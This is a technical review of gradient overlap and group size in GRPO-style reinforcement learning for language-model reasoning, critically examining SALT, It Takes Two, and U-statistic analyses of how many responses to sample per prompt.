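*SALT* uses two measures that don't need a comparison with other prompts. The *participation ratio* (PR) estimates how many directions a set of $m$ gradients spreads over. It comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ of the matrix of their inner products:

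$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If the gradients all have the same norm, the PR simplifies to $m/(1+(m-1)c^2)$, where $c^2$ is the mean squared cosine over all pairs. For example, eight gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have a PR of 2.9.

The other measure is an *effective-sample-size proxy*, which compares the sum of the signed contributions $u_i=\hat A_i s_i$ with their individual sizes:

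$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big\|\sum_i u_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i\|u_i\|^2}$$

Three simple cases show how differently the measures behave:

| $m$ signed contributions of equal length | PR | $n_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | $m$ |
| Half identical, half their exact opposites | 1 | 0 |
| All perpendicular | $m$ | 1 |

The name "effective sample size" is misleading here, because a high value means that the contributions agree, not that they are varied. A group of perfectly redundant contributions has the highest possible value, while a group with $m$ separate directions has a value of only 1. PR doesn't change when a vector is reversed, so it can't be used to tell agreement from opposition.

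The main experiments used two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The researchers repeatedly doubled the group size $G$ from 2 to 256. PR rose, but far more slowly than the number of responses. The paper describes $n_{\text{eff}}$ as levelling off in one comparison. In another, which held the total number of responses fixed, $n_{\text{eff}}$ fell as groups grew. Larger groups there also meant fewer prompts, so any measure taken over a whole batch would reflect both changes.

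Some flattening of PR is unavoidable, because it cannot exceed $1/c^2$. If all the cosines were 0.5, going from 8 to 256 responses would raise PR from 2.9 to only 4.0. If they were all 0.1, PR would rise from 7.5 to 72, still far less than the 32-fold increase in responses. The level at which the curve flattens would show how much the gradients overlap, but *SALT* plots the curves without listing their values.

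The same problem affects another of its measurements, the share of the group's total squared gradient length that lies in the group's mean gradient. For equally long gradients with a mean cosine of $\bar c$, this share equals $\bar c+(1-\bar c)/G$, so it falls as $G$ grows even if the responses have nothing in common. Only the value it approaches, $\bar c$, indicates how much the gradients overlap.

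All these figures also depend on a shortcut. Computing a separate gradient over billions of parameters for every response would be far too expensive, so *SALT* uses only the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. To check this, the researchers computed full gradients for smaller models and gradients of selected layers, called blocks, for larger ones. They compared the cosines in two ways, by their ranking over all pairs and by how often they had the same sign in pairs where the reference cosine was large:

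| Output layer compared with | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters (smaller models) | 0.71 | 82% |
| An early block | 0.58 | 75% |
| A middle block | 0.64 | 78% |
| The last block | 0.79 | 85% |
| Randomly matched responses | 0.02 | 51% |

The output layer's gradients clearly reflect those of the rest of the network, though less well for more distant layers. The PR computed from the output layer was within about 9% of the full-gradient value. But a rank correlation stays the same if every cosine is too high by the same amount, and PR does not depend on the cosines' signs. These checks therefore give more support for using the output layer to find which responses are most alike than for using it to estimate the average signed cosine, on which $n_{\text{eff}}$ depends.

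### Do correct and incorrect responses really oppose each other?

Under the derivation's assumptions, every pair of signed contributions in a mixed group has a positive expected inner product. Their sum should therefore be longer than if they were perpendicular, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ should be above 1 and grow with group size. In the four-answer example, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 4 for a group of eight with four correct answers.

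The values in *SALT* are much lower. With the 7-billion-parameter model, $n_{\text{eff}}$ averaged 0.31 for GRPO and 0.82 for DAPO over the last fifth of training. Values below 1 mean that signed contributions tend to cancel. *SALT* attributes this to a large component shared by the responses' gradients, which drops out of the update because the advantages sum to zero. If each score gradient is the sum of this shared component and an unrelated individual part, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the individual parts' share of the average squared length. A value of 0.31 would then put 69% of the squared length in the shared component, and the gradients of any two responses to a prompt, right or wrong, would have a cosine of about 0.69.

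That is very far from the predicted negative inner product between the classes, but the measurement doesn't meet the conditions of the derivation. *SALT* divides each response's gradient by its length and samples at a temperature of 0.6, and either choice can create a common component. This component may also be larger in the output layer than in the rest of the network. The formula for these two averages covers a whole mini-batch, so conflicts between prompts may contribute to the cancellation. *SALT* doesn't separate these causes.

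The amount of cancellation also depends on the task. *SALT* reports a mean cancellation severity of 0.21 on the short programming problems in HumanEval and 0.55 on one set of logic puzzles. A figure for how much responses overlap in one training run is therefore unlikely to apply to others.

Other work suggests that the gradients of at least some correct and incorrect responses overlap positively. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studies cases in which lowering the probability of incorrect responses also holds down the probability of correct ones. It traces the effect to tokens with similar internal representations in the two kinds of response, and notes that the affected samples are often nearly correct. If lowering the probability of one response lowers that of the other, their score gradients have a positive inner product.

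*DaGRPO* (2025) considers an even simpler source of overlap, the shared openings that responses to one prompt often have. A token that follows identical text has the same score gradient in every response. If a correct and an incorrect response both begin "Let $x$ be the number of apples", their advantages push the probabilities of those tokens in opposite directions. If the whole group shares the opening, the pushes cancel completely.

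The derivation concerns the average over all pairs, so neither point contradicts it. A shared opening adds a positive amount to the inner product of two responses' gradients. Where the responses diverge, the contribution is typically negative, because making one continuation more probable makes its alternatives less probable. When the sampling meets the conditions, the positive and negative amounts balance over all pairs, leaving same-class pairs positive on average and mixed pairs negative. The gradient of a response that goes wrong only in its last line can still overlap strongly with that of a correct response.

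*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) provides indirect evidence that signed contributions from the same prompt agree. With the total number of responses fixed at $N$, it compared one response to each of $N$ prompts with eight responses to each of $N/8$ prompts. Both used the same kind of baseline, computed beforehand from eight separate responses to each prompt. The gradient estimate was consistently noisier with eight responses per prompt, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

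With $r$ responses per prompt, the variance of the average contribution is

$$\frac{V_{\text{within}}+r\,V_{\text{between}}}{N}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among responses to one prompt and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the prompts' mean contributions. The second quantity also measures how much more two contributions from the same prompt agree than two from different prompts. If there were no extra agreement, both arrangements would be equally noisy. Since a variance can't be negative, the direction of the result was never in doubt, but the experiment shows that the extra agreement is large enough to detect.

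This doesn't directly contradict the cancellation in *SALT*. A common component has to cancel in GRPO because the advantages sum to zero within each group, but some of it can survive with a baseline fixed beforehand, since those advantages usually don't sum to zero. To decide between the two accounts, a study would have to report plain cosines between score gradients by class, for responses sampled at temperature 1 and without division by length.

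### How alike are the correct responses?

Averages over a class can hide large differences between individual pairs. In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether responses with similar wording also have similar gradients. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on two sets of geometry problems. From each set they took 256 questions at various points in training, with 2,048 responses in total, and compared pairs of responses that answered the same question and received the same advantage. Using equal advantages avoids the ambiguity about signs in *BPPO*, because they can't reverse the sign of the cosine.

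Yang and colleagues compared the wording of responses using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct tokens or short token sequences that two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two responses with 200 distinct tokens each, 100 of them shared, have a similarity of 100/300, or one third. On both datasets, they found a strong positive correlation between this similarity and the cosine of the gradients. They describe the Pearson and Spearman coefficients as high but don't state them.

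The correlation makes sense, since responses that share more text also share more of the token choices that make up their gradients. Comparing text takes little compute, and Yang and colleagues use it to guess which responses are redundant and leave them out of the update. But the correlation doesn't establish that responses with the same reward are generally redundant, because it could be strong even if all the cosines were small. If the analysis pooled pairs from all the questions, part of the correlation could also come from differences between questions, because some have short, formulaic solutions that vary little in wording or gradient.

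It does suggest that correct responses with little text in common have less similar gradients. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) builds on a related hypothesis, that compatible lines of reasoning adjust the same parts of a network while incompatible ones adjust separate parts. Its training method gives a bonus to correct responses whose gradients resemble the gradient of an expert's solution. If all correct responses to a prompt had nearly the same gradient, they would all get nearly the same bonus.

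In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a larger reward to a correct response whose gradient direction differs from those of the other responses in its group, especially the correct ones. They compare short summary vectors instead of full gradients. Each vector is the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's final hidden state, averaged over the response. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this training produced many more perpendicular and opposing directions within groups. The overlap under ordinary GRPO is therefore partly a result of how the model was trained, and a different reward can reduce it.

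The summary vector is a rougher proxy for the full gradient than the output-layer gradient in *SALT*. Liang and colleagues show that each layer's gradient is a linear transformation of the summary vector, but the transformation differs between responses, so two responses with perpendicular summary vectors can still have similar full gradients.

It is also uncertain how much the added variety helped. On the 2025 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt was 10.0% with GRPO and 20.1% with the new method. But a simple bonus for less predictable text, which doesn't require comparing gradients, raised it to 16.1%.

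## Does gradient overlap waste samples or reduce noise?

Two papers interpret the overlap between gradients in a group in opposite ways. *SALT* treats it as waste because what the responses have in common cancels, so a larger group takes more compute and adds little. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the reason GRPO works, because subtracting an incorrect response's gradient from that of a similar correct response removes noise. Both arguments rest on a few lines of correct algebra, but neither conclusion follows from it.

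### What cancels in a group

*SALT* splits each score gradient into the group's mean and a residual, $s_i=\bar s+\delta_i$. The advantages of a group sum to zero, so the mean drops out of the update:

$$g=\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i s_i=\frac1G\Big(\sum_i\hat A_i\Big)\bar s+\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i\delta_i=\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i\delta_i$$

The squared advantages of a mixed group add up to $G$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of the update:

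$$\|g\|\le\Big(\frac1G\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

*SALT* concludes that extra responses help only when they add residuals that point in new directions.

Losing the mean $\bar s$ loses nothing worth learning if the program samples from the distribution it differentiates and doesn't divide by length. The score gradients of all possible responses to a prompt then average to zero, so $\bar s$ is just sampling noise, an average of $G$ independent draws whose true mean is zero. Its expected squared length is $1/G$ that of a single score gradient.

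Without the baseline, the update would be the average of $R_i s_i$, which equals the average of $(R_i-\mu)s_i$ plus $\mu\bar s$. This extra term, which the baseline cancels, has mean $\nabla p/G$, the small part of the signal that RLOO restores. The rest of it is noise. If the length of a score gradient doesn't depend on correctness, subtracting the success rate $p$ from the reward cuts the mean squared length of a sample's contribution by the fraction $p$, which is 10% at a success rate of 10% and 90% at a success rate of 90%.

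The runs in *SALT* break both conditions, so the group mean can also contain a lasting component that isn't noise. This component is the same for right and wrong answers, so it carries no information about which responses are better, and a baseline is meant to cancel it.

The upper bound doesn't support the waste interpretation either. The update reaches the bound only when the residuals are proportional to the advantages. With 0/1 rewards, this means that all correct responses share one gradient and all incorrect responses share another. So for a given amount of residual length, the update is longest when the responses within each class are completely redundant.

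*SALT* found that as groups grew, the bound levelled off while the actual update became shorter. Averaging away noise has the same effect. If the score gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the update's length would be $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ times the bound, or 38% of it at $G=8$ and 6% at $G=256$. Within each group size, the update's length and the bound had a correlation above 0.95. This correlation doesn't separate the two interpretations, because perpendicular gradients would also make the update's length a fixed multiple of the bound at a given group size.

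The effective-sample-size proxy, $n_{\text{eff}}$, has a related problem. A low value doesn't show that the update has lost anything, because a component shared by the group's score gradients cancels when the contributions are summed but still counts towards their individual lengths. If such a component alone accounts for the measured value of 0.31, subtracting it from every score gradient would raise the proxy to 1 without changing the update. A group mean that is pure sampling noise also lowers the proxy, but only slightly. For eight perpendicular gradients, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, and removing the mean would raise it to 1.14.

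### Is the incorrect response a control variate?

A *control variate* is a random quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the estimate. Subtracting its deviation from that average, scaled by a suitable coefficient, reduces noise without changing the estimate's average. An appendix to *Reducing Reparameterization Gradient Variance* (2017) gives the standard result that the best coefficient multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so an uncorrelated quantity gives no reduction.

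Wu and colleagues apply this to the score gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ of one correct and one incorrect response. They prove that if $\operatorname{Cov}(g^+,g^-)>0$ and $0\le c\le 2\operatorname{Cov}(g^+,g^-)/\operatorname{Var}(g^-)$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(g^+-c\,g^-)\le\operatorname{Var}(g^+)$$

At $c=\operatorname{Cov}(g^+,g^-)/\operatorname{Var}(g^-)$, the variance of $g^+-cg^-$ is $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(g^+)$. (For vectors, variance and covariance here are summed over all parameters.) GRPO's update is proportional to the mean gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, so $c=1$ for a single pair. The variance is then no greater than $\operatorname{Var}(g^+)$ only if the covariance is at least half of $\operatorname{Var}(g^-)$. Wu and colleagues argue that the two gradients are correlated because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt,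 but they don't measure the covariance.

For a fixed prompt, the gradients of a correct and an incorrect response, $g^+$ and $g^-$, have zero covariance because GRPO samples responses independently. They can still be very similar on average, just as two rolls of the same loaded die tend to show the same number but are uncorrelated. A control variate reduces noise only if the two gradients vary together. Here, $\operatorname{Var}(g^+-g^-)=\operatorname{Var}(g^+)+\operatorname{Var}(g^-)$, so the subtraction adds noise.

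Covariance can still arise across prompts because the class means differ between prompts. Under the derivation's conditions, the two means point in opposite directions, so this covariance is usually negative. Dividing by response length, as Wu and colleagues do, could make it positive by giving both classes a common component that varies with the prompt. The subtraction would then remove that component, but advantages that sum to zero ordinarily do this.

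Wu and colleagues come close to this objection when they warn that GRPO may be ineffective if samples are generated independently at random, for example when training from scratch. But GRPO's samples are always independent given the prompt, whether or not the model is pretrained.

Another difficulty is that subtracting $g^-$ changes what the update estimates, because the average of $g^-$ is neither zero nor known. The real benefit comes from this change. The average update grows from $\nabla p/p$ to $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$ because the class means point in opposite directions. If the gradients of single responses have equal variance in both classes, then at a success rate of 50%, subtracting one incorrect response's gradient from one correct response's gradient quadruples the squared signal and doubles the variance, which doubles their ratio. Adding a second correct response instead would also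 double the ratio.

At a success rate of 10%, subtracting the gradient of one incorrect response from that of one correct response lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 38% compared with using the correct response alone, because the incorrect response adds as much noise but only a ninth of the signal. In a group of ten with one success, GRPO averages the nine incorrect responses before subtracting, and the ratio rises by 11%. GRPO can therefore benefit from incorrect responses even without any correlation between their gradients and the correct response's.

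### A control variate that works

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) uses a valid control variate in a closely related setting. Its method, TRICE, stores one solution for each question. At every step the model samples a new solution, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. The basic update makes the stored solution more probable if that solution is correct. The improved version also subtracts $\beta$ times the score gradient of the new sample. That gradient averages to zero over all samples, correct and incorrect, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

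If the new sample is correct, it becomes the stored solution, and its weight falls from 1 to $1-\beta$. If it is wrong, the update moves the model towards the stored solution and, with weight $\beta$, away from the new sample. Phan and colleagues set $\beta$ to the success rate on the other questions in the batch, so that it doesn't depend on the sample it multiplies. At a success rate of 90%, nine in ten samples are correct and each has a weight of only 0.1. The variance approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy. When the model rarely succeeds, $\beta$ is close to zero and its many wrong samples have little influence.

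The result resembles the contrast in Wu and colleagues, which subtracts a scaled incorrect gradient from a correct one, but the justification is different. GRPO's baseline works in the same way as TRICE's subtraction. $R_i s_i$ covaries with $s_i$ because the two are identical whenever the response is correct, and $s_i$ has a known average of zero. The baseline subtracts the group mean that *SALT* describes as cancelled, multiplied by the mean reward.

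A different route leads to the same conclusion. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is a *U-statistic*, an average of one function over all pairs of draws. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update is $(G-1)/G$ times the average over pairs of

$$\tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing, and a mixed pair contributes half the difference between the correct and incorrect score gradients, so the contrastive description of GRPO is accurate. In a large group, nearly all of the random variation comes from the average of $(R_i-p)s_i$, the update that an oracle would make if it knew the true success rate $p$. This part shrinks like $1/\sqrt G$, while the remaining variation shrinks like $1/G$. Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent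 to this oracle. The result doesn't require the responses to be correlated, but it is less informative for small groups, where the remaining variation still matters.

Some experimental evidence also supports the view that extra responses reduce noise. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with groups of two, four and eight responses, and computed an effective rank, a measure similar to the participation ratio, for the gradients of selected layers. The rank was about 2 at every group size. Two responses can't span more than two directions, so the result for pairs is uninformative, but eight could have spanned many more.

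Larger groups nevertheless learned faster, which is the opposite of what the waste interpretation predicts. The paper's explanation is that larger groups give a better estimate of the difference between correct and incorrect responses, even though they add no new gradient directions. This isn't a clean test, though, because larger groups also produce a zero gradient less often, and that alone would speed up learning.

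### When can one response stand for its class?

Samples can still be redundant enough to waste computation. If all correct responses had the same gradient and all incorrect responses shared another, one response from each class would determine the direction of the update, and backpropagating through the rest would be unnecessary. How close real groups come to this depends on the cosine similarity between the gradients of responses in the same class.

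The following calculation isn't taken from any of these papers. Assume that the score gradients of one class have expected squared length $L^2$, and that the expected inner product of two independent draws is $cL^2$, so that their cosine is about $c$. The expected inner product of two draws equals the squared length of the class mean, which is therefore $cL^2$. The average of $n$ draws has expected squared length $cL^2+(1-c)L^2/n$, and its expected inner product with the class mean is $cL^2$. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine between the average and the class mean:

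$$\cos\approx\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/n}}$$

| Cosine within the class ($c$) | $n=1$ | $n=8$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

At an average cosine of $c=0.9$, one response estimates the class mean nearly as well as eight. At $c=0.01$, one response's gradient is almost perpendicular to the class mean, eight still give a poor estimate, and it takes more than 900 to reach a cosine of 0.95. The average cosine therefore has to be large, not just positive, to justify discarding responses.

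Even a large cosine can mislead if it comes from a component that correct and incorrect responses share. If the whole group shares 69% of the squared length of each gradient, a single correct response has a cosine of at least 0.83 with its class mean. But the shared component cancels when GRPO subtracts the incorrect responses, and what remains of a single pair could be almost all noise. Redundancy in the update depends on the cosine after removing whatever the two classes have in common, which none of the measurements of gradient similarity include.

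*BPPO* tests the idea directly by updating on only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect response from each mixed group. With groups of 16 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school problems was 76.5%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary GRPO. This result is consistent with a high cosine, but a low cosine could give the same accuracy because the program fills the freed places in each batch with pairs from other prompts, which averages the noise of individual pairs over more prompts.

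### Reweighting the advantages

*SALT* keeps every response but changes the advantages so that fewer of the contributions to the gradient cancel. Take a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, or $m=BG$ responses in total, and let $a$ be the list of their advantages. SALT first computes an output-layer gradient for each response. It then takes the inner product of every pair of these gradients, divides it by $m$, and puts the results in an $m\times m$ *Gram matrix*. With 32 prompts and eight responses each, the matrix has 256 rows.

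Each eigenvector of this matrix is a list of $m$ weights, one per response. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the weightings under which the gradients add up to the longest vectors, and those with the smallest are the weightings under which they nearly cancel. The method keeps the top $k$ eigenvectors, where $k$ is the participation ratio rounded to a whole number. The space they span is the *dominant subspace*. If $P$ denotes projection onto it, the new advantages are

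$$a'=Pa+\alpha\,(I-P)\,[a]_+,\qquad \alpha=\max(0,\,1-n_{\text{eff}})$$

Here $[a]_+$ keeps the positive advantages and sets the negative ones to zero. The first term is the part of the original advantages that lies in the dominant subspace. The second term restores some of what the projection removed, but only from responses with positive advantages. It restores more when cancellation is severe. GRPO's objective then uses $a'$ in place of $a$.

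*SALT* states that its new update is no longer an unbiased estimate of GRPO's gradient, and does not guarantee convergence or steady improvement. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the new update differed from GRPO's by 16% of its length. The new advantages also don't have to sum to zero within a group, so part of the shared component can return to the update.

The accuracy gains are fairly consistent. The researchers trained the two distilled DeepSeek models on two sets of mathematics problems with both GRPO and DAPO, running five random seeds per setting. Average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark rose by 2.4 points. With GRPO on the MATH training problems, it rose from 51.2% to 53.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 66.9% to 69.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Six models from several families gained an average of 3.0 points over GRPO.

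Some settings showed little or no gain. With DAPO on the MATH problems, the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 31.1% to 30.6%. The larger model, trained with GRPO on the same problems, went from 94.9% to 95.2% on MATH-500, where it had little room to improve. One of its largest gains was 4.0 points on the 2024 AIME, or about one more problem solved out of 30. The confidence intervals account for variation between seeds but not for the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

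It is much less clear that reduced cancellation explains the gains. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH:

| Method | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.31 | 66.9% |
| GRPO, reweighted | 0.80 | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 0.82 | 65.8% |
| DAPO, reweighted | 1.00 | 68.2% |

DAPO without reweighting has a slightly higher $n_{\text{eff}}$ than reweighted GRPO, yet its accuracy is 3.9 points lower. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, so this comparison isn't decisive. But reweighting also gave DAPO nearly as large an accuracy gain as it gave GRPO, with a much smaller rise in $n_{\text{eff}}$. Reweighting should raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ somewhat anyway, because it favours weightings under which the gradients reinforce each other.

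The best evidence for the cancellation account comes from other tasks. Reweighting improved scores by 1.3 points on HumanEval's programming problems, where cancellation was mild, and by 3.7 points on the logic puzzles with the strongest cancellation. Two benchmarks with intermediate cancellation followed the same order. However, the model solved 78% of HumanEval before reweighting, compared with 58% of those puzzles, so it also had less room to improve on HumanEval.

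Removing parts of the method from the 1.5-billion-parameter runs eliminated most of the gain:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2% |
| Dominant part only | 51.9% |
| Restored part only | 51.6% |
| Negative advantages restored as well | 51.3% |
| Random subspace instead of the dominant one | 51.2% |
| Fixed $\alpha$ | 51.9% |
| Full method | 53.6% |

The random subspace is the most informative control. It changes the advantages by the same formula but without using the actual gradients, and it did not improve on GRPO. This suggests that the gradient information matters, whatever the reason.

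A further control is harder to trust. The researchers randomly shuffled the new advantages among the responses, which lowered $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 0.80 to 0.43. They report that the shuffled advantages differed from GRPO's by 24%, exactly as much as the unshuffled ones. A full shuffle should give a difference of more than 100%, because the new advantages would be unrelated to GRPO's. Either the researchers did not shuffle the full list, or the figure is wrong. They also give no accuracy for this control.

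The reweighting slows training by 7.7% on average. For the larger model on MATH, a run took 26 hours and 22 minutes instead of 24 hours and 7 minutes. Training still requires generating every response and backpropagating through it.

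## How many responses should be generated for each prompt?

Unlike reweighting, smaller groups would save generation compute, which the program could use for other prompts. At a fixed budget of $N=BG$ responses per step, a larger group size $G$ gives a better estimate of each prompt's success rate but a poorer sample of the training set, because the step covers fewer prompts.

### The error of a single update

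The U-statistic analysis by Zhou and colleagues leads to a formula for this trade-off. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refine it and use it to set the group size during training. It applies to the RLOO form of the update. The expected squared distance between the update and the true gradient is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

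To see where the terms come from, take one prompt with success rate $p$ and write each baseline as $b_i=p+e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error in estimating $p$ from the other $G-1$ responses. The prompt's update is then

$$\frac1G\sum_i(R_i-b_i)s_i=\frac1G\sum_i(R_i-p)s_i-\frac1G\sum_i e_is_i$$

The first sum on the right is the update with a perfect baseline. It averages to $\nabla p$, and its variance is $1/G$ times that of a single contribution, which gives the $c_2$ term. The last sum is the noise from the imperfect baseline, and it averages to zero because $e_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$. Each $e_i$ has variance $p(1-p)/(G-1)$, and averaging over the group brings in another factor of $1/G$, which gives the $c_3$ term. The two sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

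The constant $c_2$ measures how much $(R_i-p)s_i$ varies among responses to the same prompt. The constant $c_3$ is the average over prompts of $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2+\|\nabla p\|^2$. The constant $c_1$ measures how much $\nabla p$ varies from prompt to prompt. Only more prompts, not more responses per prompt, can reduce the error from this variation.

With a fixed budget, $B=N/G$, and the error becomes

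$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big)$$

A larger group improves the baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts. The derivative with respect to $G$ is proportional to $c_1-c_3/(G-1)^2$, and setting it to zero gives the best group size:

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

The best group size is 4 when $c_3$ is 9 times $c_1$, and 8 when $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$. In the second case, with $c_1=1$, the two terms that depend on $G$ add up to 15 at $G=8$, 20.3 at $G=4$ and 19.3 at $G=16$. Doubling the best size therefore increases the sum slightly less than halving it does.

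Gong and colleagues measured the constants on five tasks after 150 training steps. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four of them and a 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math-17k, the competition problems released with DAPO. The ratio $c_3/c_1$ ranged from 7 to 507. On all five tasks $c_3$ was close to $c_2$, between 0.91 and 1.01 times as large. These ratios determine how much error each group size adds compared with the best one:

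| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $G$ | Extra error at $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting between number bases | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 74% | 420% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 73% | 4% | 0.1% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 78% | 6% | 1% | 4% |

On the two mathematics sets, any group size from 8 to 64 comes within about 10% of the lowest possible error. Groups of two do much worse because the baseline for each response is the single other response, which adds about as much noise as the responses themselves. Large groups raise the error more on the base-conversion task than on the mathematics sets. For the other two synthetic tasks, the best group size is about 7 for prime factorisation and about 6 for decimal arithmetic.

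The same constants also measure redundancy. With a perfect baseline, two contributions from the same prompt have a correlation of $c_1/(c_1+c_2)$. This is about 0.003 on GSM8K and 0.002 on DAPO-Math-17k, so a second response to the same prompt adds nearly as much independent information as a response to a new one. On base conversion the correlation is 0.12. These figures come from the last four of the models' 28 layers, and earlier layers could differ. Still, the figures are strong evidence that responses to one mathematics problem do not mostly duplicate each other.

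Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal because its formula contains neither $N$ nor the number of steps. That is true for a fixed model, but the formula's constants depend on the current policy. Gong and colleagues found that the best size changed between checkpoints of the same run. Sizes chosen at the first step tended to be too large for later steps.

The formula also leaves out ordinary GRPO's division by the standard deviation and by response length, its repeated updates on one batch, and its KL penalty. It assumes plain gradient ascent, whereas most training runs use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter.

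### Adjusting the group size during training

The formula requires estimates of $c_1$ and $c_3$ during training. Gong and colleagues get them from a pilot sample, a separate set of prompts with several responses each. The training program draws a pilot sample at step 0, at step 25 and then at every fiftieth step. Each time, it uses the formula to choose $G$ and sets the number of prompts to $N/G$ until the next pilot.

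The constant $c_1$ is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the noise. The variance of the prompts' measured gradients overestimates it, since each measured gradient contains sampling noise. With $g$ responses per pilot prompt, the estimate is too high by $c_2/g+c_3/(g(g-1))$ on average. For the GSM8K constants and $g=16$, this bias is about 21 times $c_1$, and the program would set the group size to about 5 instead of 18.

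Subtracting the bias can make the estimate of $c_1$ zero or negative, and the formula then selects the largest $G$ allowed. Gong and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uncertainty. For each candidate $G$, they estimate $c_1G+c_3/(G-1)$, add 1.28 standard errors of that estimate, and choose the $G$ with the lowest total. The penalty is largest for large groups because $G$ multiplies any error in $c_1$. This rule gave a lower average error than both simpler estimates in 27 of 30 combinations of pilot size.

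The training results are positive but modest. With Qwen3-8B trained on the DAPO problems, these were the average accuracies over ten mathematics benchmarks:

| Group size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.8% |
| 8 | 43.7% |
| 16 | 44.2% |
| 32 | 41.4% |
| 64 | 44.5% |
| Adaptive | 45.1% |

The adaptive method beat the best fixed group size by 0.7 points. But a fixed size of 32 scored about 3 points below both 16 and 64, a dip the error formula doesn't predict. If chance can change a run's score by that much, a 0.7-point lead isn't strong evidence that the adaptive method is better. In smaller experiments on GSM8K and synthetic tasks, with five random seeds each, the adaptive method generally had the highest accuracy throughout training. It also scored best on all three benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on code, averaged over eight attempts per problem. The method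 added 7% to 10% to the training time.

### The case for two responses

Despite the noisy baseline, Wu and colleagues propose generating only two responses per prompt, the smallest group that can contain both a correct and an incorrect response. They compared $G=2$ with $G=16$ on two versions of Qwen2.5-Math and on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. They trained on MATH and on a random subset of the DAPO problems, each with about 7,500 problems, and every run made ten passes over its set. The runs with $G=2$ used 150,000 responses, 12.5% of the 1.2 million used with $G=16$, and took 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that these runs kept 98.1% of the performance.

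That percentage includes the models' score before training. The table below uses accuracy on a single attempt, estimated from 32 samples per problem and averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the improvement at $G=2$ as a share of the improvement at $G=16$.

| Model and training set | Before training | $G=16$ | $G=2$ | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 34.3% | 33.4% | 94% |
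| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 39.9% | 40.4% | 103% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1% | 35.9% | 33.9% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3% | 42.9% | 41.7% | 94% |

Overall, pairs kept about 94% of the gain and lowered accuracy by one point, which is still a very good result for an eighth of the responses. The distilled model, which had the longest response limit, lost the most. In 32 attempts per problem, it solved 56.4% of AIME 2025 problems at least once after training with $G=16$ and 46.8% with $G=2$, not far above its 42.8% before training. However, AIME has only 30 problems, and on the same measure the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did 4.6 points better with pairs than with $G=16$.

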